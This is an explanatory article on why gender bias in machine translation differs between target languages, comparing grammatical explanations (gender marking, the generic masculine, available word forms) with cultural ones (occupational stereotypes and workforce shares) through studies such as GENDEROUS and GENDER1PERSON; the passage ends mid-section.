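# Why gender bias in machine translation differs between target languages

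## How languages mark gender, and what a translator has to decide

Machine translation uses software to turn a text in one language (the source language) into a text in another (the target language). When the text mentions people, the software often has to present them as men or women. It produces more men than women overall, and the women are concentrated in a few occupations such as nursing and cleaning. Researchers call this gender bias. Finnish, for example, has one pronoun, *hän*, where English has "he" and "she", so a Finnish text that says "*hän* is a doctor, *hän* is a nurse" doesn't specify either person's gender. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, put the Finnish sentences through Google Translate and DeepL and got "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

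The pattern also varies with the target language. English sentences that come out mostly masculine in Spanish come out mostly with no gender in Dutch, partly because the two languages differ in what their grammar requires speakers to specify.

### Three types of language

Linguists say a language has gender only if different kinds of noun make other words change form, which they call agreement. Corbett's *Number of Genders* illustrates this with three Russian sentences about things lying on a table. The verb "lay" is *ležal* for a magazine, *ležala* for a book and *ležalo* for a letter, and only the noun causes the change. Words for males follow the pattern of "magazine" and words such as "sister" follow the pattern of "book", so these genders are called masculine and feminine. A noun's own ending doesn't settle its gender, since *djadja* ("uncle") looks feminine but takes masculine agreement.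 A language can also have separate words for boys and girls without having a gender system, as Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, does. Somewhat over half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no gender system.

Translation research usually sorts languages by how they mark a person's gender. In a genderless language, such as Turkish or Finnish, neither nouns nor pronouns mark it. A Turkish speaker can still add a word like *erkek* ("man"), but the grammar doesn't require it. In a notional gender language, such as English, nouns like "doctor" and "neighbour" can refer to anyone, and gender appears in "he", "she", "his", "her" and a few nouns like "woman". (Psychologists tend to call this a "natural gender language".) In a grammatical gender language, such as Spanish, Greek or Ukrainian, every noun has a gender, and articles, adjectives or verbs have to match it. The gender of nouns for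 objects is mostly arbitrary. As *Does Gender-Fair Language Pay Off?* points out, the word for "table" is masculine in German and feminine in French. The gender of nouns for people mostly matches whether the person is a man or a woman.

These categories are rough. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses five groups instead. It puts Basque among genderless languages with a few traces of gender, and Dutch and Norwegian in a separate group between German and English. Dutch sorts its nouns into classes as German does, but most Dutch nouns for people have no separate masculine and feminine forms. A study can therefore correctly list Dutch as a grammatical gender language and still find that Dutch occupation nouns behave like English ones.

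### One sentence in five languages

In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) tested translation systems on English sentences such as "The assistant finished the work". The variant "The doctor finished the work" shows the differences between languages well because it contains no clue to the doctor's gender. Each word that reveals the gender is in bold.

| Target language | If the doctor is a man | If the doctor is a woman | Where gender shows |
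|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Doktor işi bitirdi. | Doktor işi bitirdi. | nowhere |
| Dutch | De arts maakte het werk af. | De arts maakte het werk af. | nowhere |
| German | **Der Arzt** beendete die Arbeit. | **Die Ärztin** beendete die Arbeit. | article, noun |
| Spanish | **El doctor** terminó el trabajo. | **La doctora** terminó el trabajo. | article, noun |
| Ukrainian | **Лікар закінчив** роботу. (*Likar zakinchyv robotu.*) | **Лікарка закінчила** роботу. (*Likarka zakinchyla robotu.*) | noun, past-tense verb |

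A translator into Turkish has nothing to decide. A translator into Dutch doesn't either in this case, because *arts* ("doctor") can refer to a man or a woman, and the article *de* goes with both masculine and feminine nouns. Hackenbuchner and colleagues explain that most Dutch occupation nouns have no feminine counterpart, and that existing counterparts can mean something else. For example, *boerin*, formed from *boer* ("farmer"), usually means a farmer's wife.

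Ukrainian has no articles, but its past-tense verbs agree in gender with their subject, so both the noun and the verb show whether the doctor is a man or a woman. In the present tense, only the noun would show this. Past-tense verbs also mark the speaker's gender, even when the sentence has no noun. "I worked" is *pratsiuvav* from a man and *pratsiuvala* from a woman.

The word for "work" also has a gender (feminine in German and Ukrainian, masculine in Spanish), which is unrelated to the doctor's. *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* (Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica, 2026) gives a longer example, in which an experienced woman doctor enters the first renovated room. "Experienced", "doctor" and "entered" are feminine because the doctor is a woman, while "first" and "renovated" are masculine because the word for "room" is masculine.

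Suppose the next English sentence is "She was tired." Dutch marks gender on the pronoun, as English does. Spanish normally drops the pronoun and marks gender on the adjective (*Estaba cansada*). Turkish still doesn't mark gender. In Ukrainian, the pronoun, verb and adjective are all feminine (*Vona bula vtomlena*). One English "she" now determines the form of five Ukrainian words, including the noun and verb of the previous sentence, and a system can get some of them right and others wrong. Hackenbuchner and colleagues found such mixtures, including a German sentence with a masculine article before a feminine noun, and counted them as errors.

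### Epicene nouns and the generic masculine

Some nouns in grammatical gender languages, called epicene nouns, have a single form for men and women. French *extrémiste* is one, and Universal Dependencies' *Gender*, part of a project that describes the grammar of many languages in one scheme, lists the Ukrainian for "judge", *suddia*, as another. The translator usually still has to choose a gender, because the words around the noun change with it. The Greek for "doctor", *giatros*, is epicene, and only the article at the start of the doctor sentence changes, from *O giatros* for a man to *I giatros* for a woman.

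In *Assumed Identities* (2025), Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues gave Google Translate an English sentence about six people going into a bar, each identified only by occupation. In the Greek output, the doctor, the CEO and the plumber were masculine, while the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner were feminine. The Greek nouns for "doctor" and "secretary" have the same form for men and women, so only the article (*enas* or *mia*) marked the doctor as a man and the secretary as a woman.

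Usage is also changing. Greek has long had one word for a member of parliament, *vouleftis*, but the feminine *vouleftria* is increasingly used alongside it. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada (2022) note in *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation* that some Spanish women doctors use the masculine noun with a feminine article, *la médico*. Ukrainian can similarly pair a masculine noun with a feminine verb. The form of the noun therefore does not always show whether a translation refers to a woman or a man.

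Some nouns have a fixed grammatical gender, whoever they refer to. French *la personne* ("the person") is always feminine, and *l'individu* ("the individual") is always masculine. German *Reinigungskraft* ("cleaner") is always feminine, even when it refers to a man. Hackenbuchner and colleagues counted German sentences with *Reinigungskraft* as neutral translations, meaning that they do not state the person's gender. A program that only looked for feminine articles would have counted these sentences as referring to women.

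Grammars of many languages prescribe the generic masculine, the use of a masculine form for a person of unknown gender or for a mixed group. Ukrainian has a feminine plural for women programmers, *prohramistky*, but Ivanovs and colleagues explain that a single man in the group requires the masculine *prohramisty*. Italian has the same convention, called the "inclusive masculine", which Mohammadi (2025), in *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*, describes as still controversial. Mohammadi adds that until recently Italian had no feminine words for higher professional positions, so writers had few alternatives to the masculine.

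The rule is fairly recent in some languages. Gygax and colleagues trace the French version to seventeenth-century grammarians who thought men nobler than women. Before then, French writers often named both sexes, as in *les auteurs et autrices*. German grammars began to promote masculine nouns as covering both sexes only at the start of the twentieth century. In English, nineteenth-century prescriptive grammarians attacked the singular "they", which had been in use for centuries, and favoured "he". Some countries are now moving away from the rule. Global Voices' *Gender equality in Ukrainian language* (2022) reports that Ukraine's 2019 orthography includes rules for forming feminine profession nouns. Such nouns were already in use before then. The Ukrainian translation of *Harry Potter*, begun in 2002, calls Professor McGonagall a *profesorka*.

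The generic masculine makes gender bias harder to measure. *El doctor terminó el trabajo* may mean that the doctor is a man, or only that the writer did not know the doctor's gender and used the masculine by convention, though readers may not take it that way. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada observe that translation systems learn from texts that mix this convention with newer, more inclusive ones, and that an isolated sentence often doesn't show which one its writer followed. To account for this, Ivanovs and colleagues scored their systems twice, once counting a masculine Ukrainian form as correct when the English gave no gender, and once without that assumption.

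Still, the rule can't fully justify Google Translate's output. It applies to nurses too, so a translator who followed it consistently would have made everyone in the Greek bar masculine. Google Translate did so for only half of them.

### What a language must convey

In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson asks what a Russian needs to know to translate the English sentence "I hired a worker". The Russian verb has one form if the hiring was completed (*nanjal*) and another if it was not (*nanimal*). The noun has one form for a man (*rabotnika*) and another for a woman (*rabotnicu*). The English sentence gives neither piece of information. An English speaker might find it "irrelevant or indiscreet" to be asked whether the worker was a man or a woman, but the Russian sentence requires an answer. Jakobson does not mention that the Russian past-tense verb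 also agrees with the speaker's gender, so a man would write *nanjal* and a woman would write *nanjala*.

Translating into Russian also loses information, because the Russian sentence does not show whether the English had "hired" or "have hired", or "a worker" or "the worker". Building on the anthropologist Franz Boas, Jakobson concludes that languages differ "in what they must convey and not in what they may convey". For example, a Turkish speaker can choose whether to say that a doctor is a woman, while a Spanish speaker has to indicate something about the doctor's gender in almost any ordinary sentence that mentions one.

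The word "almost" is needed because Jakobson allows for workarounds. Some languages have one form for exactly two things and another for more than two. A translator putting "She has brothers" into such a language must either guess the number or write, clumsily but faithfully, that she has "either two or more than two". A translator can do the same with gender by naming both forms, or by finding a word such as *la personne* that leaves the matter open. Jakobson also notes that the more text surrounds a sentence, the less information its translation loses.

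Human translators who lack the context choose a gender themselves. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, a dinner guest remarks, "Same cook I suppose, Maxim?", and the book never reveals whether the cook is a man or a woman. In *Aspects of translating gender*, Nissen compares five published translations. The cook is a woman in the French, Portuguese and German versions and a man in the Italian and Spanish ones. In translations of a Bernard Shaw play, "one of my secretaries" is masculine in French, Italian and German, but feminine in Spanish and Portuguese. Two German translations of a Shakespeare sonnet, six years apart, also differ, with one addressing the "fair friend" as a woman and the other as a man. The grammar of these languages requires a gender in each case but doesn't determine which one. Nissen leaves open whether the translators of *Rebecca* drew on what they knew of English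 manor houses or on what they expected of cooks at home.

A machine translator has to make the same choice. The term now covers both dedicated neural systems and general language models. Dedicated systems, the technology long associated with Google Translate and DeepL, learn from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mostly from text in single languages, and translation is only one of their uses. Both build a translation piece by piece, using the wording that their training makes most likely. If the English doesn't specify the doctor's gender, the most likely Spanish wording still does, and the sentence looks as definite to the user as any other. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada describe this as falling back on the most frequent form. How a form that is only more likely becomes a fixed choice depends on training.

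### When the source states the gender, and when it does not

Experiments on gender bias test two quite different situations, and a result from one says little about the other.

Sometimes a system gets a person's gender wrong even though the source specifies it. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built the best-known test of this, WinoMT, from English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs *la doctora*, not *el doctor*. They tested six systems on eight target languages with grammatical gender and found all six prone to such errors in every language. The errors also affect men. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) gives a WinoMT sentence in which the housekeeper is a "he" but the Italian output has the feminine *la governante*. Ondoño-Soler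 and Forcada cite an even plainer example from earlier work, in which a system translated "That nurse is a funny man" as *Esa enfermera es un tipo gracioso*, using the feminine *enfermera* ("nurse") and the masculine *tipo* ("guy") for the same person.

One sentence is enough to establish an error of this kind, but its cause is harder to identify. In the operation sentence, the system may have failed to work out whom "her" refers to, favoured male doctors, or both. The cause of a correct answer can also be unclear. If a nurse called "she" in the English is translated as feminine, the system may have used the pronoun, or it may translate nearly all nurses as women. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) criticises the standard tests on these grounds, because they check only whether the gender in the output matches the source. The informative sentences are therefore the anti-stereotypical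 ones, where the stated gender contradicts the common belief about who does the job.

"The doctor finished the work" does not state the doctor's gender, so *el doctor* and *la doctora* are both acceptable in Spanish, and neither can be wrong about the doctor's gender. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give the example of "the actor", which may become *l'acteur* or *l'actrice* in French. Neither translation is biased on its own. Bias can appear only across many translations, for example if plumbers of unstated gender always come out as men and cleaners as women. Judging it also requires a reference distribution, such as half men and half women, or the actual shares in the local workforce. A system that makes 80 per cent of its plumbers men leans masculine compared with an even split, but feminine compared with a workforce in which 95 per cent of plumbers are men.

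The two situations are not always clearly distinct. Hackenbuchner and colleagues also tested "The assistant finished their work", where "their" may mean that the writer does not know the assistant's gender or that the assistant is neither a man nor a woman. They accepted both masculine and feminine translations of "The assistant finished the work", but marked both as wrong when "their" replaced "the". The same Spanish noun phrase can therefore be counted as correct in one half of a dataset and wrong in the other.

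Choosing the right gender also depends heavily on how much text the system processes at once. A novel may name its doctor Anna on page one and call her "the doctor" on page two. A human translator remembers that the doctor is Anna, but many dedicated systems learn from shuffled sentence pairs and then translate one sentence at a time, as Ondoño-Soler and Forcada explain, so they have no information about her gender when they translate the sentence on page two. Most research is also limited to single sentences. Savoldi and colleagues classify 118 of the 133 papers in their review this way.

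## The explanation from grammar: the target language forces a choice

A translation can only show a person's gender where the target language has a form for it. Suppose a system has learned from its training texts to associate doctors with men. This association won't show in a Turkish translation, will show in a Dutch one only when the text needs a pronoun, and will show in a Spanish one from the first word, *el* or *la*. Even if the system were equally biased in all three languages, a count of masculine translations would be much higher for Spanish.

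That much is hard to dispute, but using grammar to explain differences among languages that all mark gender is more ambitious. German, Greek and Spanish all require a choice but offer different options. A feminine noun for the job may be missing or rare, and gender-neutral wording may be easy to find in one language and clumsy in another. Languages also differ in how many words must agree in gender and in how accepted the masculine is for an unknown person. Any of these differences could bias the output, even in a system that had learned nothing about who tends to become a doctor.

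### How the available forms tilt the output

The journalist Irene de Pous (2020) observed that every occupation in German has a masculine and a feminine ending, while Dutch is less regular. Italian long lacked feminine words for higher professional positions, and a translation system will seldom produce a feminine noun that writers seldom used. If this lack of feminine words had a large effect, Italian translations should use masculine forms clearly more often than German ones.

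There is little evidence for that. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, gave several language models English sentences about people at work that used "they" instead of "he" or "she". One model, TowerPlus, chose the masculine in 89.1 per cent of its gendered translations into Italian, 89.4 per cent into German, 90.6 per cent into French and 92.8 per cent into Spanish. But another, GemmaX2, chose the masculine more often in Italian (78.1 per cent) than in German (69.1 per cent). Among these four languages, the choice of model affected the results at least as much as the choice of language.

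In all four languages in the same experiments, the article usually comes before the noun, so a model translating into Italian has to produce *il* or *la* before it gets to the profession. Manna and colleagues treat the article as the point where the model selects a gender. The noun then matched the article in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, so this early choice decides the form of the words that agree with it. Agreement also makes gender harder to avoid. A Spanish writer who wants to leave a doctor's gender open has to work around the article, the noun and any adjective that follows.

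How hard it is to avoid marking gender depends on the target language's vocabulary. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) examined how 21 systems translated adjectives in English dialogue, such as "I'm stubborn", into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. Some adjectives have the same form for men and women, like Spanish *fuerte* ("strong") or Czech *absurdní* ("absurd"). Even when the English made the person's gender clear, 39 per cent of the Spanish translations were neutral, mostly because of such adjectives, compared with 19 per cent in both Czech and Icelandic. Czech and Icelandic also have a neuter gender, but it helps little because speakers don't normally use it for people. The test covered only 350 adjectives, so the percentages may not hold for the three vocabularies as a whole.

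Dawkins and colleagues then changed the context so that the speaker's or listener's gender was unknown. If the systems had been using neutral adjectives in response to unknown gender, the neutral share should have risen. It moved by no more than three percentage points for any system in any language, and most systems produced more masculine forms instead. Only singular "they" in the English had an effect, and only in five combinations of system and language. The largest effect was in Icelandic, where Claude 3.5's neutral share rose from 22 to 40 per cent, mainly because it wrote endings for more than one gender. So most of the neutral output was a by-product of which adjectives the language has.

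The last part of the mechanism is the generic masculine, which is common in German, as Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher note in *Building Bridges* (2024). It can produce a masculine default even from texts that mention men and women equally often. Suppose a collection of German texts mentions a doctor 100 times, and 30 mentions refer to a particular man, 30 to a particular woman, and 40 to a doctor whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Writers who follow the convention will use the masculine 70 times and the feminine 30 times. A system that learns from these texts and always picks the more likely form will then write *der Arzt* whenever the English gives no clue to the doctor's gender.

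In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated 1,827 sentences about occupations from Basque into Spanish and French. All the systems they tested, including GPT-5 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms. Murillo and colleagues attribute this partly to grammar, pointing out that the masculine is more frequent and grammatically unmarked in the texts the systems learn from.

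### The same sentences in four languages

A fair test of the explanation from grammar keeps the English fixed and changes only the target language. Hackenbuchner and colleagues do this with their dataset, GENDEROUS. It covers 30 occupations chosen using US labour statistics: ten held mostly by women, ten mostly by men, and ten in between. Each occupation appears in a plain sentence ("The assistant finished the work"), in a version with "their", and in 15 versions with an adjective ("The clever assistant finished the work"). None of the 510 sentences identifies the person as a man or a woman.

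In early 2025 the researchers translated them into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch with two dedicated services, DeepL and Google Translate, and two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller EuroLLM 9B. They then labelled each translation by hand as masculine, feminine, neutral or wrong.

Excluding sentences with "their", masculine translations averaged 73.5 per cent in Spanish, 72.25 per cent in Greek and 67.25 per cent in German. The highest figure was GPT-4o's 80 per cent in Spanish. Greek had no neutral translations, and Spanish and German had hardly any. In Dutch, every system produced mostly neutral translations, from 60 per cent for EuroLLM to 75 per cent for GPT-4o. EuroLLM's figure would probably have been higher if it had not got 22 per cent of the Dutch sentences wrong.

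The explanation from grammar predicts the gap between Dutch and the other three languages. The six-point difference between Spanish and German is harder to interpret. German had the most feminine translations, 17 per cent on average. But wrong translations are not counted as masculine either, and the systems often left "paralegal" in English in their German output, which counted as an error. EuroLLM had the lowest masculine share of the four systems partly for the same reason.

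The averages also depend on the mix of jobs. Outside Dutch, the systems used masculine forms for male-dominated and mixed occupations in 87 to 93 per cent of cases, whatever the adjective. Nearly all the variation came from the ten occupations held mostly by women. A test with more nurses and fewer mechanics would have produced lower masculine shares in all three languages.

For those ten occupations, the adjective affected how often the translation was feminine. Hackenbuchner and colleagues took their adjectives from earlier research on which ones tend to occur in similar contexts to words for women or for men. With adjectives associated with women, such as "pleasant" and "shy", 61 per cent of the German translations were feminine. With adjectives associated with men, the share fell to 40 per cent. It fell from 56 to 35 per cent in Greek and from 54 to 32 per cent in Spanish. (The adjective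 "stable" has to be discounted, because the systems kept translating it as the noun for a building where horses are kept.) Grammar can't account for this effect. A Spanish adjective takes its gender from the noun, so the rules of agreement don't make "shy receptionist" more likely to be translated as feminine than "serious receptionist".

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to translate the 30 plain sentences again and give every possible gender alternative. (EuroLLM's answers to this request were mostly missing, cut short or in English.) GPT-4o's answers provide a rough list of the gender options in each language.

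| Target language | Translations per sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or inclusive | Both forms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 2.4 | 47% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| German | 3.8 | 29% | 29% | 17% | 6% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 43% | 39% | 8% | 3% |
| Dutch | 2.7 | 7% | 36% | 54% | 1% |

The remaining answers contained errors. German's neutral forms include *Elektrofachkraft* ("electrical specialist"), a compound of the same kind as *Reinigungskraft*. Spanish needs longer phrases such as *la persona electricista*. In Greek, GPT-4o found almost no neutral forms. When asked for alternatives for "electrician" in Dutch, it produced two sentences with the same noun, *elektricien*, but different verbs for "finished", because the noun has no separate form for another gender.

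These figures support one part of the explanation from grammar, that a neutral wording is easier to find in some languages than in others. But GPT-4o produced feminine forms for most of the Spanish and Greek sentences when asked for them, so a shortage of feminine nouns can't be the main reason it used so few by default.

### How neutral is the Dutch output?

The Dutch result depends on how Hackenbuchner and colleagues labelled occupation nouns, many of which are grammatically masculine but also used for women. They counted such a noun as neutral if Van Dale, the main Dutch dictionary, marks it "m/v/x", meaning that it can refer to a man, a woman or a person of any gender. Van Dale's editors introduced the "x" in the 2022 edition for words that refer to people, except those that clearly indicate a biological gender, according to NL Times' *Airfryer, bodyshaming added to Van Dale dictionary*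 (2022). *Dokter* was among the words that received it. Onze Taal's language newsletter, *Taalpost* (2022), reported renewed argument over the decision in the week the edition came out.

Dutch reached this position partly through policy. Neerlandia (2001), a magazine about Dutch language and culture, describes a committee set up to make job titles neutral. The committee concluded that the masculine term had always been the basic form and so could serve as the general one. In the meantime, job advertisements had to add "m/v" to any title that had no feminine form in practice, which was most of them. Some people still support the opposite policy of using a feminine title for every woman. De Pous wrote that, after years of arguing for neutral titles, she had recently changed her own from *redacteur* ("editor") to the feminine *redactrice*. Feminine titles are more common in Flanders than in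 the Netherlands.

The Dutch exception is smaller when GPT-4o labels the translations. Hackenbuchner and colleagues had it label all of them, as well as the human annotators, and it labeled most of the Dutch ones masculine. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its labels matched the human ones at 0.14 on average in Dutch, compared with 0.69 in Spanish.

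The human labels are the better guide to what a Dutch sentence states, but a sentence can bring a gender to mind without stating it. Ooms (2023), in *Why the Final Word on Gender and Language Is Not Yet Said*, remarks that hardly anyone thinks of a woman on hearing the supposedly neutral Dutch word for "engineer", or of a man on hearing the one for "beautician".

Language models can have similar associations. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch model from scratch and examined the lists of numbers it used to represent job titles. They used words that clearly refer to men or women to find the direction that separates the two groups, then checked which side each job title fell on. Generic titles tended to fall on the male side, even in sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). The model is an older type that doesn't translate,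 so the result is only indirect evidence about translation systems, but it suggests that a Dutch noun without gender marking can still have a male association.

The sentences with "their" reveal such associations. A Dutch translator can avoid gender here by writing *het werk* ("the work") or *hun werk* ("their work"), but can also choose *zijn werk* ("his work") or *haar werk* ("her work"). GPT-4o's translations stayed neutral in 70 per cent of cases. DeepL and Google Translate had given mostly neutral translations for the same 30 occupations without "their", but when the English included it, 70 and 73 per cent of their translations were masculine. A typical result was *De kapper is klaar met zijn werk* ("The hairdresser has finished his work"), while the housekeeper's work was translated as *haar werk*. For DeepL and Google Translate, adding one word that could show gender was enough to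 turn mostly neutral output into mostly masculine output, which is the clearest support in the dataset for the idea that Dutch nouns merely hide the bias.

In the other three languages, "their" mostly produced more errors. The share of neutral translations stayed between 0 and 7 per cent. DeepL and Google Translate often treated "their" as plural, so one firefighter became several in German and Spanish. In Greek, 43 per cent of Google Translate's sentences contained an error.

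### When the gendered word describes the writer

Serbian and Russian, like Ukrainian, mark the gender of a person who writes "I", so grammar can force a choice of gender even when a sentence mentions no occupation. A Serbian man who is happy with a purchase writes *Srećan sam što sam ovo kupio* ("I am happy that I bought this"), while a woman writes *Srećna sam što sam ovo kupila*.

*GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) used this to test systems entered in the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups and companies compare their systems every year. The test used 1,000 Amazon reviews, 100 from each of ten product categories, and every review used "I" at least ten times. Only 15 reviews stated the writer's gender, and 14 of those writers were women. Forty systems translated the reviews into Russian and 35 into Serbian.

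A program then found the words that agreed with "I". It classed a review as masculine or feminine if more than 70 per cent of those words had that gender, and otherwise as mixed. The gender score for a set of reviews is

100 × (masculine reviews − feminine reviews) / all reviews

so that 100 means every writer became a man, −100 means every writer became a woman, and 0 means equal numbers of each.

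The overall score was 33.8 for Russian and 39.0 for Serbian. In Russian, about 65 per cent of the translated reviews used masculine forms for the writer and 31 per cent used feminine ones. The program found no gendered word referring to the writer in only 1.6 per cent of the Russian translations and 0.5 per cent of the Serbian ones. The Russian figure may be too high, because in a trial the program missed about a quarter of the relevant Russian words. Because so many words have to agree with the writer's gender, a translation can also be inconsistent, and about 4 per cent of the Serbian reviews switched between masculine and feminine forms for the writer.

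Grammar explains why nearly every writer acquired a gender. It does much less to explain which one. The verb endings are the same whether the product is a lipstick or a video game, but the scores were far apart:

| Product category | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | 85.1 | 83.6 |
| Musical instruments | 84.5 | 82.5 |
| Tools and home improvement | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| Pet supplies | 5.5 | 19.0 |
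| Baby products | −28.1 | −14.1 |
| Beauty and personal care | −42.7 | −27.6 |

Seven systems in each language had an overall score between −10 and 10, which Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski count as balanced. These scores were balanced because of the choice of products, as opposite leanings for different products cancelled out. In Russian, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.7 overall, but 77 for video games and −77 for baby products. No system leaned towards feminine writers overall.

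Two of the commercial systems, which the conference kept anonymous, behaved differently in the two languages. One scored 2.3 in Russian and 86.7 in Serbian, while the other scored 46.9 and 3.7. Both languages are Slavic and require a gender for the writer in much the same places. If Serbian grammar encouraged masculine output more than Russian grammar does, the two systems' scores should have shifted in the same direction.

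Human translators also chose masculine forms for a review's writer more often in an earlier and much smaller study by Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, which had 14 reviews per category. They never chose feminine forms in the reviews of musical instruments.

### Why the nurse is a woman

Occupations pose the same problem. A system guided only by grammar and convention would write *el doctor* and *el enfermero* in Spanish, but in practice systems nearly always translate "nurse" as feminine. In the GENDEROUS results, hardly any translations of "nurse" into German, Greek or Spanish were masculine.

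Grammar can account for the German translation of "nurse". The traditional word, *Krankenschwester* (literally "sister of the sick"), can only refer to a woman, so a system that picks the most familiar noun also picks a gender. This doesn't explain the Spanish translation, because *enfermero* and *enfermera* differ only in the last vowel. It also doesn't explain the Greek bar sentence, where the nouns for the doctor and the secretary are epicene, meaning that each has the same form for men and women. Google Translate had the same choice of articles for both nouns but chose a different one for each.

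German has a similar pair among the jobs held mostly by women. *Friseur* ("hairdresser") and *Rezeptionist* ("receptionist") both form the feminine by adding *-in*. Hackenbuchner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results for these jobs. Its coefficients imply that when DeepL translates the plain sentence, it has about an 87 per cent chance of making the hairdresser masculine, compared with about 8 per cent for the receptionist. The endings can't explain this difference. It also doesn't simply follow the US workforce, in which 92 per cent of hairdressers are women.

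The same job can be translated with a different gender even when the target language stays the same. When the GENDEROUS systems translated from English into Spanish, receptionists were hardly ever masculine. When Murillo and colleagues translated from Basque into Spanish, receptionists were masculine nearly nine times as often as expected from the Basque workforce, and the ratio for housekeepers was even higher. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems in their study consistently made feminine. Spanish grammar was the same in both studies, but the sentences and most of the systems were different, so the source language may not be the only cause.

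## The explanation from culture: the same occupation has a different gender in different countries

In 2023, women made up 74.3 per cent of physicians in Latvia and 72.7 per cent in Estonia, according to Eurostat's *Healthcare personnel statistics* (2025). The share was around 25 per cent in Japan and South Korea, according to the OECD's *Doctors by age, gender and category*. The average across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, passed one half that year for the first time. Someone known only to be a doctor is therefore likely to be a woman in Latvia and a man in Japan.

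The explanation from culture is that translation systems learn from texts written in societies with different ideas about who does which job. A system could therefore make the same English occupation masculine in one language and feminine in another, even if both grammars offered the same options. Culture might explain why Spanish output makes the doctor a man but the nurse a woman, which grammar does not explain.

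The high Baltic figures go back to Soviet rule, which lasted for most of the period from 1940 to 1991. The Soviet state wanted women in paid work and encouraged them to go into medicine, which is why there are so many women doctors today, according to the magazine Geographical. But women did not get an equal share of the senior posts. Few Russian women doctors work in surgery or academic medicine, and women in Russian medicine earn on average 6 per cent less than their male colleagues. Women are also more than 70 per cent of physicians in Romania, which was communist but never part of the Soviet Union.

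Elsewhere the change is more recent. Women's average share of doctors across OECD countries was 29 per cent in 1990, 38 per cent in 2000 and 46 per cent in 2015, according to the OECD's *Women make up most of the health sector workers* (2017). A translation system trained on several decades of text therefore learns partly from a time when most doctors were men.

The share of women in an occupation can also differ from what people believe about who does the job, and from how texts describe it. Most doctors in Russia are women, for example, but a Russian newspaper can still refer to them as *vrach* ("doctor"), a masculine noun used for both men and women. Only the texts affect a translation system directly, so a country's workforce affects the system only to the extent that it changes what people write.

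### How far countries agree about jobs

The best evidence on how people perceive the gender of occupations comes from estimates that psychologists collected for reading experiments. In *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns*, Misersky, Gygax and colleagues (2013) asked students to estimate the share of women in up to 422 groups of people, mostly occupations but also groups such as golfers and cat owners. The students chose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and were told to estimate the real proportions, not the ones they would prefer.

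The study covered Czech, English, French, German, Italian, Norwegian and Slovak, with 1,408 students in the final sample. In the languages with grammatical gender, the questionnaire gave both the masculine and the feminine form of each noun, because the masculine alone might have made students think of more men. That would have made it hard to separate the effect of grammar from the effect of the stereotype.

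The seven groups of students mostly agreed. The researchers compared how each pair of language groups ranked the nouns, using a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.86, between English and Slovak, to 0.96, between Czech and Slovak. The average estimated percentages of women for a few nouns show both the agreement and the exceptions.

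| Role | Czech | English | French | German | Italian | Norwegian | Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 11 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| Beauticians | 87 | 84 | 86 | 85 | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Dentists | 56 | 38 | 39 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 49 |
| Bookkeepers | 72 | 48 | 39 | 48 | 45 | 53 | 71 |
| Bankers | 60 | 32 | 34 | 46 | 34 | 45 | 35 |
| Cleaners | 85 | 71 | 43 | 75 | 77 | 74 | 87 |

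Bookkeeping seems to show a real cultural difference. Czech and Slovak students thought most bookkeepers were women, while the other students put the share of women near or below one half. The pattern for dentists is similar but weaker.

Most of the gap between the Czech and Slovak estimates for bankers comes from the choice of word. The Czech questionnaire used *bankovní úředníci*, which means bank clerks. Slovak students rated the two jobs separately, estimating that 56 per cent of clerks and 35 per cent of bankers were women. Word choice probably also explains the French estimate for cleaners. The questionnaire called them *techniciens de surface* ("surface technicians"), an official-sounding title, and students estimated far fewer women than in any other language. A French translator could instead write *femme de ménage* ("cleaning woman"), which specifies a woman. Words for the "same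 occupation" can therefore express different ideas in different languages, and a translation system chooses the word as well as its gender.

The raters were students, most of them women, and the samples ranged from 60 for Norwegian and Slovak to 800 for Italian. The countries are also close neighbours. *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns* (2023) extended the ratings to Chinese, Finnish and Russian. Still, correlations this high are a problem for the explanation from culture, at least within Europe. If French and German speakers rank jobs in nearly the same order, their stereotypes can explain different translations of a few nouns, but probably not a large overall difference in bias between the two languages.

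### Stereotypes, texts and job titles

Culture can affect translation only if beliefs also appear in texts. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) looked for this link between beliefs and texts in 25 languages. They studied the general association of men with careers and women with family, not stereotypes about particular jobs.

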